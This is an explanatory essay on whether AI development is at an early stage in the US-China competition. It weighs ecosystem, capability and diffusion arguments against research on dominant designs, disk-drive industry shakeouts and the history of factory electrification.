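# Is AI development still at an early stage, and can an ecosystem advantage still be won?

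## What does it mean to say that the AI race is at an early stage?

Companies in the United States and China build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and American politicians and executives usually describe the competition between the two countries as a race. Many of them add that the race is at an early stage and that whoever builds the largest ecosystem will keep the lead. An ecosystem advantage is a lead that comes from the users, developers, suppliers and standards around a product rather than from the product's quality, so a company can hold one even while a rival sells something better.

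David Sacks, a technology investor who advised President Trump on AI in 2025, argued in a radio interview that December that those who "build the biggest ecosystems" win technology races (Hugh Hewitt, *David Sacks, President Trump’s Czar On AI*, 2025). He said that the company with the most apps in its app store, or the most developers writing for its product, gets "powerful lock in", and that a country that falls behind finds it hard to catch up. Six months earlier, the news site MeriTalk reported, Sacks had said that the United States would have won if American technology made up about 80 percent of the world's computing power five years from then.

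Sriram Krishnan, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, said in September 2025 that "the metric is market share" (Axios, *How the White House defines the AI race with China*, 2025). The official position, in the White House's *AI Action Plan*, is that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem "will set the global standards". Sacks and Krishnan have both since left their posts. Krishnan left at the end of June 2026 to start an AI policy institution, according to *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down* (Constantin, 2026).

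### The terms of the argument

Sacks's reasoning comes from the economics of software and relies mostly on six terms. A complement is a product or skill that makes another more valuable, as charging stations do for electric cars. A platform is a product on which others build complements, as app makers do on a phone's operating system. A network effect exists when a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. For example, a messaging app is useless to its first user but becomes hard to avoid once all of that person's friends have it.

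The other three terms describe what happens when a user thinks of leaving. The switching cost is the money, time and risk of moving from one supplier to another. Someone who changes banks, for example, may spend an afternoon redirecting a salary and a dozen regular payments. Multi-homing means using several competing products at once, like a household that pays for two streaming services. Lock-in means that users stay with a product they would leave for another if there were no switching cost. A family may want a different brand of phone but keep the old one because their photos, paid apps and group chats are on it.

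Sacks's best example from AI itself is CUDA, the software that developers use to program chips from Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips. China has several hundred thousand AI developers who, Sacks told Hewitt, would rather stay with Nvidia's tools than rewrite their work for chips from Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival. That rewriting is a switching cost. Chatbot users may not face a comparable one, since someone who already uses two chatbots side by side has done most of the work of leaving either.

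### Three premises

The ecosystem claim combines three premises, and each can be true or false without the others:

1. AI is in a formative period, a time in which designs, leaders and standards can still change at moderate cost.
2. An ecosystem advantage lasts once a company or country has won it.
3. The present window of opportunity, during which a newcomer or a follower has an unusually good chance of gaining a lasting position, will close.

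If the first premise is false, the contest is effectively over and latecomers are wasting their money. If the second is false, an early win brings little benefit. If the third is false, there is no hurry, because a better product can displace the leader as easily in ten years as now.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, wrote in a blog post at the end of 2025 that "we are still in the opening miles of a marathon" (quoted in NDTV's *Focus will shift from hype to real world use for AI*). In the same post, he wrote that the industry had "moved past the initial phase of discovery" and was entering widespread diffusion, meaning the spread of the technology among users, firms and countries (reported in Windows Central's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella really wants you to stop calling AI slop*). The two statements are compatible if the first is about use and the second about invention. Calling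 AI "early" is therefore vague unless one specifies what is early.

The usual evidence for the second premise is 5G, the current generation of mobile networks, in which Huawei won contracts across much of the world. The Standard's *AI execs say US must increase exports improve infrastructure to beat China* quotes Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, who told the US Senate in May 2025 that "whoever gets there first will be difficult to supplant". AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025), a guest commentary, disputes the comparison because a country that buys Huawei's 5G equipment must also run Huawei's 5G software, whereas an AI chip is general-purpose hardware that can run anybody's model. This objection is sound for the link between chips and models, but it does not refute the link that Sacks described between chips and the tools for programming them.

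The third premise is the vaguest. In written testimony, *Winning the AI race*, Smith (2025) predicts that the "fastest first mover" will probably win the contest to export AI. Sacks's five-year test sets a date of about 2030 for judging the result, but the window could close well before then or stay open long after.

The first two premises are also in tension. Evidence that market shares are still moving supports the view that AI is in a formative period, but it also casts doubt on whether any lead won so far will last. A defender of the claim therefore has to explain why market shares will stabilize. One possible cause is a dominant design, the product architecture that most firms and buyers come to treat as standard. Another is that switching costs slowly build up as companies organize their work around one supplier.

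### The layers of the AI stack

Krishnan and Sacks both speak of the whole "stack", meaning the set of layers that AI depends on. Smith explained the idea to the Senate by comparing it to electricity. After Edison's light bulb, lighting a city still required power plants, fuel, a grid, standard circuits and appliances to plug in.

Energy is the bottom layer of AI. China added over 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, and the equivalent of the entire US power grid over the past four years, according to Chan's testimony to Congress, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026). The next layer is chips, where Nvidia leads and Huawei is the main Chinese alternative. Above that are data centres and cloud services, which run the chips and rent them out. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, mostly on this layer and the chips inside it.

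The layer above the hardware is the models, the trained systems that produce text, code or images. Customers can use a closed model only through its owner's service, while anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and run them. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI ‘race’?* (2026), R. David Edelman, a technology policy researcher at MIT, compared a closed model to eating at a restaurant and an open one to getting the recipe. The next layer is the software that runs models as agents. It lets a model work through a task with many steps, opening files and running commands. Applications, such as ChatGPT or Microsoft's Copilot, are the layer that most people see.

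A large share of one layer need not bring a large share of the next. AI Frontiers counts 103 AI models from Chinese developers in 2024, of which 100 were trained on American hardware. Under Sacks's test of computing power, a data centre in Malaysia full of Nvidia chips counts towards an American victory even if every model in it comes from the Chinese company Alibaba. Krishnan preferred to count tokens, the fragments of text, sound or image that a model processes. The tokens processed in that data centre could be credited to the United States for the chips or to China for the models. Market share can therefore be measured in several ways, and the measures can move in opposite directions.

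The layers also differ in maturity. Electricity generation is a mature industry. In AI chips, Nvidia had at least 90 percent of the Chinese market before 2023, and Chinese makers had taken nearly 41 percent of it by 2025, according to the industry figures in Chan's testimony. Such a large shift in about three years suggests that the market is still forming. But American export controls and Beijing's drive for self-sufficiency caused much of the shift, so it is weak evidence of how easily developers change chips without government intervention. Humanoid robots, which combine AI with manufacturing, are at an early stage by almost any standard. Unitree, a leading Chinese maker, announced that it had built over 5,000 of them in 2025.

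### Which race?

The AI race is both between companies and between countries. Sacks himself has described the market for the most advanced models as a duopoly of Anthropic and OpenAI, which lead in market share, revenue growth and capability (Wallstreetcn, *AI巨头喊放慢，是在跟美国政府讨价还价*, a Chinese summary of an interview). If that is right, a start-up that hopes to sell frontier models is late. The gap between countries is smaller than talk of dominance suggests. In June 2026 Sacks put the American lead over China at six to nine months (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). Alvin Graylin, a technology executive and a fellow of the Asia Society, put it at two to three months (Graylin, *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*). These estimates differ by a factor of three, which shows how loosely people measure the gap, but China is still a contender under either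 one.

Competitors may also be pursuing different goals. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, said on the Brookings podcast that American laboratories concentrate on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do basically any cognitive task a human can. Chinese policymakers, in Chan's account, want AI in factories, hospitals and government offices, and care less about reaching a threshold first. How far along the race is depends on which goal is meant. Edelman thought it arguable that a form of AGI already exists, in which case the race to the threshold is late or finished. Putting AI to wide use might still take decades, as it did with electricity.

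In *AI Race*, Prasad and Welch describe AI as an indefinite race, meaning one with no finish line. A definite race, such as a marathon, has a clear end and a result nobody can reverse, and positions along the way do not matter. Their example of an indefinite race is the building of battleships by Britain and Germany before 1914. Neither navy could win for good, either could recover from a setback, and each feared being behind at any moment.

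A race with no finish line has no early stage in the sense that a marathon does. We can still ask, as the first premise does, whether positions can change at moderate cost. That question has an answer for each layer and each market whether or not there is a finish line, but the marathon image that Nadella and Smith both use tends to obscure it.

### Four positions on what decides the outcome

Those who put the ecosystem first hold that the most widely used technology wins. Besides Sacks, Krishnan and Smith, they include Benjamin Jensen and Yasir Atalan, who argue in CSIS's *Tokenpolitik* that the main strategic question is who will build the AI stack in other regions. Lisa Su, chief executive of the chipmaker AMD, warned senators that other technologies will fill the gap if American ones do not spread abroad, according to The Boston Globe's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman and other US tech leaders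 testify to Congress*. The argument is not wrong just because the people who make it most often are selling the technology they want the world to adopt, but their interests are relevant. AMD sells chips and Microsoft sells cloud services, so both gain directly from a policy of maximum exports. Sacks and Krishnan came to government from technology investing.

A second group puts capability first, arguing that the best models bring economic and military power and that users will follow. Prasad and Welch, writing during the debate over a proposed six-month pause on systems stronger than GPT-4, feared that a country with transformative AI would pull away exponentially in economic output, and that even a brief Chinese lead might tempt Beijing to move against Taiwan. The Wire China reported that the wish for a lead in AGI helped motivate the Biden administration's controls on chip exports. Dario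 Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said at the Axios event where Krishnan also spoke that selling American chips to China defeats the aim of market share, because the chips help improve Chinese models. Anthropic competes with the makers of those models. Graylin adds that the loudest advocates of a decisive lead are AI laboratories and their investors, who stand to gain lighter regulation and more public money from it. The position depends mainly on whether a capability lead can compound until followers cannot close the gap. When Hewitt asked Sacks about this, he would say only that it was possible.

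Advocates of the diffusion-first and ecosystem positions both focus on adoption, but ecosystem advocates ask whose products the world uses, while diffusion advocates ask how much a country's own economy gains from AI, whoever made it. Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, has asked whether the United States is "racing toward the wrong finish line" while China builds AI into its industry. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, which reports Froman's question, cautions that this contrast leaves out harder questions, such as each country's actual capacity to spread the technology. Smith belongs in this group as well as the first, because he told the Senate that the countries that gain most from a general-purpose technology (one that is used across most of the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions) are often not the ones that invented it. Microsoft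 sells AI to businesses at home and abroad, so it stands to profit under either approach.

Finally, some hold that "race" is the wrong frame. Chan said that it "flattens everything". Edelman thinks that on the American side it is largely an after-the-fact justification for policies with other motives, and The Wire China notes that companies invoke the race when they ask for energy projects, an end to state regulation and access to copyrighted data. In the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, Sam Roggeveen quotes the writer Dan Wang, who prefers to speak of winning "the AI future" because Chinese laboratories would probably soon follow any American breakthrough. Roggeveen replies that how much coming second matters depends on the conflict. Being second to build the atomic bomb would have mattered enormously in the Second World War, but it mattered much less in the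 Cold War.

Graylin, who spent 35 years helping American multinationals build technology businesses in China and wants narrower export controls, also rejects the idea that the race has a finish line. But Graylin agrees with Sacks that AI is in part a "platform race", in which adoption by an ecosystem determines the outcome. The same essay reports that the most popular model among users of Cursor, a programming tool, changed nearly every month in 2025. If users switch that easily, a lead in models does very little to lock them in, and the platform worth winning must be at another layer of the stack.

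## How do researchers tell an early stage of a technology from a late one?

Economists and management scholars use several signs to judge how far an industry has developed, including frequent changes of leader like those among Cursor's users. Their main tool is the industry life cycle, a model of how a new product goes from many experimental versions made by many firms to a standard version made by a few. In this model, an industry's stage depends on the state of competition, not its age in years. Disk drives took about 30 years to reach a standard form, and the number of American laser makers was still growing more than 30 years after the industry began.

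### From many designs to one

James Utterback and William Abernathy, two American scholars of manufacturing, set out the basic model in 1975. At the start, nobody is sure what buyers want or what the technology can do. Firms sell small numbers of very different products and compete by changing the product. A specialised factory would be a bad investment, because next year's product may need different machines. Eventually one architecture becomes the dominant design. Firms can then build large plants for it, they start to compete on price, and their engineers spend more time improving production. The American car industry had long been at this stage by the early 1970s, when cars varied greatly in styling but shared the same basic structure and mechanical system.

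*Technological Discontinuities and Dominant Designs* (Anderson and Tushman, 1990) extends this sequence into a cycle that can repeat. A breakthrough starts an "era of ferment", in which new designs compete with each other and with the old technology. The era ends when one design becomes dominant, and small improvements follow until the next breakthrough. Anderson and Tushman looked for this pattern in the history of cement, glass and minicomputers, going back to 1888 for cement. Where patents were not a significant factor, a single standard generally followed each breakthrough. The first version of a breakthrough never became the dominant design, and the design that did was behind the best technology of its day. Having the most advanced product during the era of ferment is therefore weak evidence that a firm's design will become the standard.

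The economist David Teece argued in 1986 that who profits from an innovation depends partly on whether its design has settled. Before then, a pioneer may bet on the wrong version, and imitators can learn from the mistake. Afterwards, success depends more on what Teece called complementary assets, such as factories, distribution and after-sales service. If the innovation is easy to copy, the profits may go to whoever owns those assets. The early American television industry fits this argument well. *Entry-timing strategies* (Fosfuri, Lanzolla and Suarez, 2013) cites research which found that firms with experience in making radios survived longer in television than firms without it, and that the larger and more experienced entrants dominated the industry throughout its history.

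### Why most producers leave

The number of producers usually rises for some years and then falls, often steeply, in what economists call a shakeout. Agarwal and Gort (1996) use a scheme that divides a product's life into five stages by net entry, the number of firms entering minus the number leaving. First a handful of sellers start the market, then many others follow, entry and exit come into balance, exits exceed entries, and finally the number of firms levels off. Agarwal (1998) found that trends over time followed the expected patterns for most products, and that patenting eventually declined.

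Researchers agree less on what causes shakeouts. AcaWiki's *Technological extinctions of industrial firms*, a summary of work by Steven Klepper and Kenneth Simons, lists three explanations. One is that a dominant design emerges and drives out firms that backed a different one or cannot produce cheaply. Another is a major invention that most firms fail to master. Boyan Jovanovic and Glenn MacDonald tested that idea on American tyre makers in *The Life-Cycle of a Competitive Industry*. Many tyre makers left the business in the 1920s, and car sales do not seem to explain why. The data suggest that the cause was instead the Banbury mixer, a rubber-mixing machine invented in 1916.

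The last explanation is Klepper's own. *Entry, Exit, Growth, and Innovation over the Product Life Cycle* (1996) presents a model in which large firms gain more from research because they can apply the results to more units. A new process that saves a dollar per unit is worth a million dollars a year to a firm that makes a million units, but only $10,000 to a firm that makes 10,000. The larger firm can afford more research, so it improves faster and grows further, until small firms and would-be entrants can no longer make a profit. The model doesn't depend on a dominant design or a great invention, so if Klepper is right, a market can close to newcomers while products still differ a good deal.

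The timing of shakeouts varies more than the simple model suggests. Argyres, Bigelow and Nickerson argue in *Dominant designs, innovation shocks, and the follower's dilemma* that exits often rise long before a dominant design appears. They attribute this to "innovation shocks", in which unexpectedly high demand for a single product forces rivals to reposition themselves. In lasers, by contrast, the shakeout came late. Different kinds of laser served separate markets for decades, until an advance in one kind in the late 1980s allowed it to compete in several of them. The number of producers began to fall in the mid-1990s. A falling number of firms shows that competition has become harder, but researchers need to know the cause before concluding that designs have settled.

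### When the window opens and closes

*Perfect timing?* (Suarez, Grodal and Gotsopoulos, 2015) proposes that the best time to enter a market is after a dominant category emerges and before a dominant design does. A dominant category is the concept that most people use for a group of products that meet similar needs and compete with each other. The window for entry is therefore the period when people agree on what kind of thing the product is but not yet on how to build it.

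MIT Sloan Management Review's *Mastering the 'Name Your Product Category' Game* reports that the winning name for a product category typically appears just before a phase of rapid growth and consolidation, so its appearance can be a warning that the time for entry is limited. The article gives the example of snowboards. A similar product went on sale in 1966 as the "snurfer", then Jake Burton Carpenter introduced the word "snowboard" in the 1970s, and his company went on to dominate the industry. Agreement on a name can take many attempts. Smartphone makers used more than 200 category labels for new products from about 2000 onwards.

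A firm that enters before the window opens may find that customers are not ready for its product, and that the suppliers and makers of complements it needs do not exist yet. Rapid technical change adds to these problems. Fosfuri and colleagues report that several studies agree that early entrants are tied to older technology, while later ones use newer technology to make better products. After the window closes, a newcomer faces large rivals with low costs, known brands and years of manufacturing experience.

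The window is therefore shorter than the formative period. That period begins well before there is a recognised product category, but a firm that commits that early has worse prospects than one that waits a little. Even if AI is in a formative period, now may not be a good time to enter.

Waiting can also be sensible for a firm that is already in the market. *Disruptive Timing* mathematically models a contest between an established firm and a newcomer with a different technology. In some cases, the established firm lets the newcomer take market share while the new technology is immature, then switches to it later, and the two firms share the market. Before the switch, an observer would probably have concluded that the established firm had lost.

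### A test on disk drives

In *Strategies for Survival in Fast-Changing Industries*, Christensen, Suarez and Utterback (1996) used makers of hard disk drives to test the idea of a window. A revised version appeared in *Management Science* in 1998. The industry suits this test because a trade publication, *Disk/Trend Report*, had recorded practically every firm in the world that announced a drive, along with the technical details of every model. The data therefore include the failures that histories of successful companies leave out.

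Between 1976 and 1990, 124 firms entered the industry and 100 of them failed. The number of active firms rose to more than 50 in 1983, then fell by about half by 1989. Firms failed even though demand was growing, with the value of drives produced rising 35 percent a year between 1975 and 1989.

Christensen and colleagues identified four innovations that made up the dominant design. Two were architectural, meaning that they changed how the parts of a drive work together:

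- The Winchester architecture, which IBM introduced in 1973, sealed the disks, heads and motors inside a dust-free case.
- The intelligent interface, which Quantum introduced in 1983, put the electronics that control the drive on a chip inside it.

The other two were components: a flat motor under the disks and a particular type of motor for moving the heads. Maxtor, which had just entered the industry, announced the first drive with all four features in 1983.

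The researchers then estimated each firm's hazard, the probability that a firm still in the industry leaves it in a given year. Their equation has the form ln(h / (1 − h)) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …, where h is the hazard, a is a separate constant for each year, and each x is a characteristic of the firm, such as its sales or whether it used the Winchester architecture. A negative b means firms with a higher value of that x were less likely to leave. The yearly constants account for anything that affected all firms at once, such as a recession.

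Five characteristics remained in the final model, and all lowered the hazard. They were the Winchester architecture, the intelligent interface, entry between 1980 and 1983, entry into a new market segment with an architectural innovation, and large sales. The interface result was borderline, at a significance level of 7 percent. The two component innovations, the number of competitors and the growth of the industry did not help to predict survival.

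The order of entry did not matter either once the model included the other characteristics. If anything, later entrants did slightly better. But a firm that entered in 1980–83 had a 67 percent probability of leaving in its fifth year, against 85 percent for one that entered at another time. An architectural innovator in a new segment had a 64 percent probability of leaving in its sixth year, against 83 percent otherwise.

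Those percentages are so high because they describe a hypothetical firm that was at a disadvantage in almost every other way. It was small, ignored the dominant design and had a nearly 90 percent chance of failing in its first year. Hardly any such firm would have reached a fifth year, so the gap between the two figures is more informative than their level. The evidence also comes from one industry, and the firms that adopted the winning architecture may simply have had better managers. Still, the result is evidence against the belief that the first to enter has the advantage. The firms with the best odds entered just before the design settled, more than two decades after IBM sold the first disk drive in 1956.

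### Recognising a dominant design at the time

Christensen and colleagues chose 1980–83 as the window because they already knew when the design had settled, information a manager in 1980 did not have. Only 12 percent of the drives introduced that year had the Winchester architecture, although it had been on the market for seven years. By 1985 the share was 88 percent. The theory's main weakness as a guide to action is that researchers usually identify a dominant design after it has won, when the window has by definition already closed.

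Some researchers use a rule of thumb that a design is dominant once it has more than half of the market. But a design can come close to that mark and then lose. In 1982, 42 percent of new disk drives used a stepper motor, a cheap motor that moves the heads in fixed steps. Disks expand and contract with temperature, so fixed steps only worked if the tracks of data were far apart. By 1987 nearly all makers had gone back to an older type of motor that moves continuously. An engineer who understood the limits of the stepper motor might have predicted this in 1982, but nobody could have predicted it from market share alone.

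The opening of the window is easier to observe than its closing, because anyone can follow which names buyers, journalists and competitors use. A firm may therefore know that the window is open without knowing how long it will stay open. A dominant design is also not necessarily permanent. Christensen and colleagues wrote that a new technology could make the disk-drive design they studied obsolete and start the pattern again, and flash memory has since replaced disks in most laptops.

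### When one layer settles before another

The design of a complex product rarely settles all at once. Disk drive components kept improving after the drives' architecture had become standard, with data tracks per inch rising from 450 in 1983 to 4,500 in 1994. In 1990 the industry would have looked young to someone who considered only the components, but mature judged by its architecture, which was the better guide to whether firms would survive.

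Computer networks use different standards at different levels. In the 1990s, several standards for connecting the computers within an office competed, including Fast Ethernet and ATM. One had won by the end of the decade. The contest did not displace the Internet's protocols, which operate at another level.

When standards compete, a supplier can miss the winning one or back a losing one. Missing the winner does more harm early on, while backing a loser does more harm later. Arrieta, Fontana and Brusoni (2023), in *On the strategic use of product modularity for market entry*, modelled how firms can reduce this risk with modular products, which consist of separate parts joined by well-defined interfaces. The first version costs more than a product built as a single unit because the firm has to design the interfaces, but adding a module for another standard is then cheaper than designing a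 whole new product. In the model, firms enter early with modular products that support several standards, and single-standard products come later in the cycle. The argument was developed to explain entry into the office-network industry of the 1990s.

Researchers compare supporting several standards to multi-homing. A supplier that does this can enter while the contest is undecided, without knowing which standard will win. This weakens the case for hurrying to choose a side. However, the strategy works only where an interface exists, and a supplier that supports every standard does little to make any of them dominant.

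The open standards in that market also had no single owner, and no firm could change them alone. Similarly, the dominant disk drive's four main features came from four different firms, and the whole industry adopted them. A market can therefore settle on a standard without giving anyone an ecosystem advantage. The White House expects the largest AI ecosystem to set global standards, but even if it does, those standards might not favour it.

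### Signs of an early or late stage

The most common reason for calling a technology early is that few people use it yet. Low adoption shows that there is room for growth, but established firms may capture nearly all of it. Anderson and Tushman found that sales always peaked after a dominant design had emerged. In the disk-drive industry, the best time for entry had already passed by 1984, the year after Maxtor's announcement. The industry sold fewer than 2 million units that year and more than 25 million a year by 1990.

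Price competition is a better sign of how far products have converged. In 1984 the cost of making a 20-megabyte drive differed by as much as 40 percent between the largest producer and the fifth largest. Firms with high costs could survive because their products suited particular customers. By 1990 the difference was under 5 percent, and high-cost firms could no longer survive that way. A fall in price alone is a weaker sign, because technical progress makes products cheaper at every stage.

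Turnover among leaders is harder to interpret. The leaders of one generation of disk drives tended not to lead the next, and Christensen and colleagues suggest that this pattern may hold mostly before a dominant design emerges. The most popular model on Cursor could change every month because new firms are reaching the top or because the same few are taking turns, and only the first would suggest that the market is still open to new firms.

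The table lists the main signs. They are most useful when applied to one layer of a technology at a time and when several agree.

| Sign | Early reading | Late reading | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence of designs | Rival products work in basically different ways | New products share an architecture and differ mainly in components | A popular design may be temporary, like the stepper motor |
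| Entry and exit of firms | More firms enter than leave | Exits exceed entries for several years | One invention or hit product can cause exits before designs settle, and generous investors can delay them |
| Turnover of leaders | New firms often reach the top | The same few firms lead through several product generations | A few established firms may take turns, or a leader may be waiting to adopt a newcomer's technology |
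| Price competition | Products differ so much that high-cost firms survive | Products and production costs are similar, and buyers choose on price | Prices also fall because of technical progress, or because firms sell at a loss to gain users |
| Share of possible users reached | Small | Large, with sales mostly to existing users | Most growth can come after the window for entry has closed |
| Settled standards | Several incompatible standards compete, and cautious suppliers support more than one | Nearly all suppliers support the same standard | The standard may cover only one layer, and an open standard may give no firm an advantage |

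## What does the history of industrialisation say about early leaders?

Studies of industries such as disk drives show how firms win or lose a place in a market, but governments care more about whether an early lead in a technology makes a country richer and more powerful than its rivals. Much of the research on that question is about the industrial revolutions. Britain led the first, which began in the late 18th century. The United States became the leading economy during the second, between about 1870 and 1914, and stayed ahead of Japan when computers spread in the late 20th century.

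Scholars broadly agree on these outcomes but not on their cause. If the cause was leadership in invention, a country should try to build and sell the best AI. If it was widespread use, the country should concentrate on getting AI into ordinary workplaces, even if the AI comes from abroad.

### Leading sectors or diffusion?

In the conventional account, a new technology creates a few fast-growing industries, which scholars call leading sectors. The country that dominates innovation in these sectors earns monopoly profits, and its industries that supply them or buy from them grow too. FAI's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner, who wrote that great powers have risen through "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors". Tim O'Reilly, a technology publisher, thinks today's AI industry works on the same assumption, with the best models in place of steel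 or cotton.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues against this account in the book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). In Ding's theory, economic power moves to the country that spreads a general-purpose technology through its economy faster and more widely than its rivals. The spread takes decades because each industry has to learn how to use the technology. It also depends on what Ding calls skill infrastructure, meaning the schools, technical standards and links between universities and companies that produce large numbers of competent engineers.

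The two accounts imply different timing, so historians can check them against the record. If leading sectors are decisive, the gains should come early, while the innovator still has a monopoly, and mostly in the new industries. If diffusion is decisive, they should come decades later and in many industries at once. Ding does not offer the theory as a complete explanation of national power. In an interview with ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, he said that in the book he asks only how technology gave Britain its lead in productivity, if technology was the driving force at all.

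### Ding's three cases

Ding's main example from Britain is the puddling process, developed by Henry Cort in the 1780s, which made wrought iron cheap and plentiful. Iron goods were a small share of British exports and brought in little monopoly profit. In a Stanford HAI interview, *What Previous Industrial Revolutions Can Reveal about the U.S.-China Race for AI* (2022), Ding says that the process had little effect on growth until about 1815, after cheap iron had encouraged precision machining and manufacturers in many trades had begun to use iron machinery. The delay of about 30 years fits the diffusion theory. But both theories predict that Britain would lead, since it was strong in both invention and use, so its lead does not favour either theory.

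The contest between the United States and Germany is a better test. The conventional account treats chemicals as the leading sector of the late 19th century. Germany was the strongest country in chemicals, so this account predicts a German lead. Ding looks instead at machine tools, which cut and shape metal parts. Britain, France and Germany were more advanced in science than the United States and made very sophisticated machine tools, but American firms used the tools in far more industries, to make products from interchangeable parts. The United States became the world's leading economy, as the diffusion theory predicts.

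Ding attributes the American success to training. The Morrill Act of 1862 funded universities that taught "the mechanical arts". Ding says the number of universities rose from fewer than 20 to more than 100 within a few decades, and many of them set up engineering programmes. Britain trained too few mechanical engineers. Germany trained plenty, but they concentrated on theory, had weak links to industry and were slower to agree on standard practices.

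This result depends on which industries count as leading. In retelling the conventional account, O'Reilly presents the American successes in electrification, the combustion engine and mass manufacturing as the leading sectors of the period. With that list, the leading-sector theory also predicts an American victory. Historians compile such lists after they know who won, which makes the theory hard to refute and weakens any claim to have refuted it.

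In the 1980s the American policy establishment feared that Japan's dominance of consumer electronics and semiconductors would make it the world's leading economy, according to *Tomorrow's Electricity*, Wellisz's (2024) review of Ding's book. Japan did lead the world in those industries but did not overtake the United States. Ding's explanation is that the United States spread computing more widely through its economy. O'Reilly adds that it did so mainly through software, which took computers into every kind of business.

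Frey (2025) offers another good explanation in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise*. He argues that Japan's closely coordinated business groups were excellent at refining known products but poor at exploring new ones. Japanese car workers were 17 percent more productive than American ones by 1980, and about two-thirds of Japanese research and development went into improving production processes. This strength became less useful when the most important innovations moved to software. Frey also credits American antitrust policy, which forced open the markets that IBM and AT&T had controlled. In this explanation, the United States won because it was better at invention. That is closer to the leading-sector theory, with software as the leading sector, than to Ding's theory.

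The Japanese case shows that a country can dominate the industries that nearly everyone considers decisive, which in the 1980s were chips and hardware, and still be disappointed, though it does not prove that diffusion decides who leads. Policymakers who now choose a layer of the AI stack to dominate could make the same mistake.

### Why electric factories took forty years

The standard explanation for slow diffusion comes from Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford. In 1990 he compared the computer to the dynamo, the machine that generates electric current. Economists were puzzled that productivity had hardly improved even though companies had bought so many computers. David answered that the same thing had happened when factories adopted electricity.

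*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how a factory worked before electricity. One steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts under the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even if only a few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory.

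Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and factories probably first used it to drive machinery a year later. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, a single motor drove 1,200 looms this way. Around 1900, steam still provided about 80 percent of the power for factory machinery. Electric motors provided less than 5 percent, and only 3 percent of homes had electric light, according to Faster, Please's *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*. Electricity had overtaken steam by 1920 and provided about 78 percent of factory power in 1929.

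Meanwhile, engineers changed how power moved inside the factory. With "group drive", each motor turned a short shaft for a small group of machines. With "unit drive", every machine had its own motor, so the factory no longer needed overhead shafts. It could then be a light, single-storey building with machines arranged in the order of the work. Materials moved faster and more reliably in this layout, and workers could change one department without shutting down the rest.

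The large gains came only with this redesign. Devine's figures show that output per hour of work in American manufacturing grew by 1.3 percent a year before 1919 and by 3.1 percent a year afterwards. Output per unit of capital fell by half between 1879 and 1919, then rose by half in the next ten years.

David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, use a broader measure, total factor productivity. Its growth is the growth in output that remains after subtracting growth in capital and labour, each weighted by its importance in production. In manufacturing, it grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 percent a year between 1919 and 1929. The improvement occurred in 13 of the 14 main groups of manufacturing industries. The diffusion theory predicts such a broad improvement, which would be odd if a few leading sectors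 had been responsible.

David and Wright give several reasons for the delay. Many steam-powered factories still worked well, so replacing them early did not pay. Electricity from utilities became much cheaper only after 1914–17, when large power stations and regional networks replaced small local plants. The investment boom of the 1920s then gave firms the chance to build new factories.

Higher wages also contributed to the productivity boom. The First World War and the immigration laws of the 1920s ended mass immigration from Europe, and industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to prices, than ten years before. Employers became more selective and workers stayed longer. The boom therefore had two largely independent causes, and its timing depended partly on a war and immigration policy. This is a good reason not to treat 40 years as the natural delay for a general-purpose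 technology.

### What happened to the follower

Britain was behind the United States in electric power, with many small local suppliers and no national grid. Parliament created the Central Electricity Board in 1926, and the board built most of the grid between 1929 and 1933. By the end of the 1930s, British factories used electric power about as widely as American ones. David and Wright attribute this quick recovery to Britain's position as a follower, which let it adopt a well-developed technology without repeating the pioneer's mistakes. Japan also kept pace with American factory electrification from the mid-1920s.

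Britain gained less from electricity, however. Total factor productivity in British manufacturing grew by 1.9 percent a year between 1924 and 1937, well below the American rate in the 1920s. David and Wright think education was part of the reason. American high schools supplied workers who could read, calculate and learn new routines quickly, while Britain let its apprenticeship system decline without replacing it. Britain eventually matched the United States in its use of factory electricity, but during the 1920s the United States had widened its already large lead over Britain and Germany in output per worker. Britain's experience supports Ding's emphasis on skills and suggests that a country could buy the same AI as everyone else and benefit much less from it.

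### Installation, crash and deployment

Carlota Perez, a Venezuelan economist, has a theory of how finance drives this process. She counts five technological revolutions: the industrial revolution from the 1770s; steam and railways from the 1830s; steel, electricity and heavy engineering from the 1870s; oil, cars and mass production from the 1910s; and information and communications technology (ICT) from the 1970s.

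Each revolution begins with an installation period. New technologies appear, investors see the first big profits, and speculation grows into what Perez calls a frenzy. The bubble then bursts, and a turning point follows in which governments often write new rules for finance and industry. In the deployment period that comes next, "the fabric of the whole economy is rewoven" (Perez, quoted in Stratechery). In the mass-production revolution, Henry Ford's assembly line started in 1913, the turning point came in the 1930s, and full deployment was the post-war boom of 1945–71.

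A crash destroys financial claims but leaves the infrastructure in place. Creative Strategies' *The AI Bubble Question* gives the example of the fibre-optic cable that companies laid during the dot-com boom, which seemed wildly excessive in 2001 but was all in use by 2010. WorldCom and Global Crossing, two of the largest builders, went bankrupt in 2002. Early, heavy spending can therefore benefit an economy without benefiting the companies that did the spending.

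### Openings for latecomer countries

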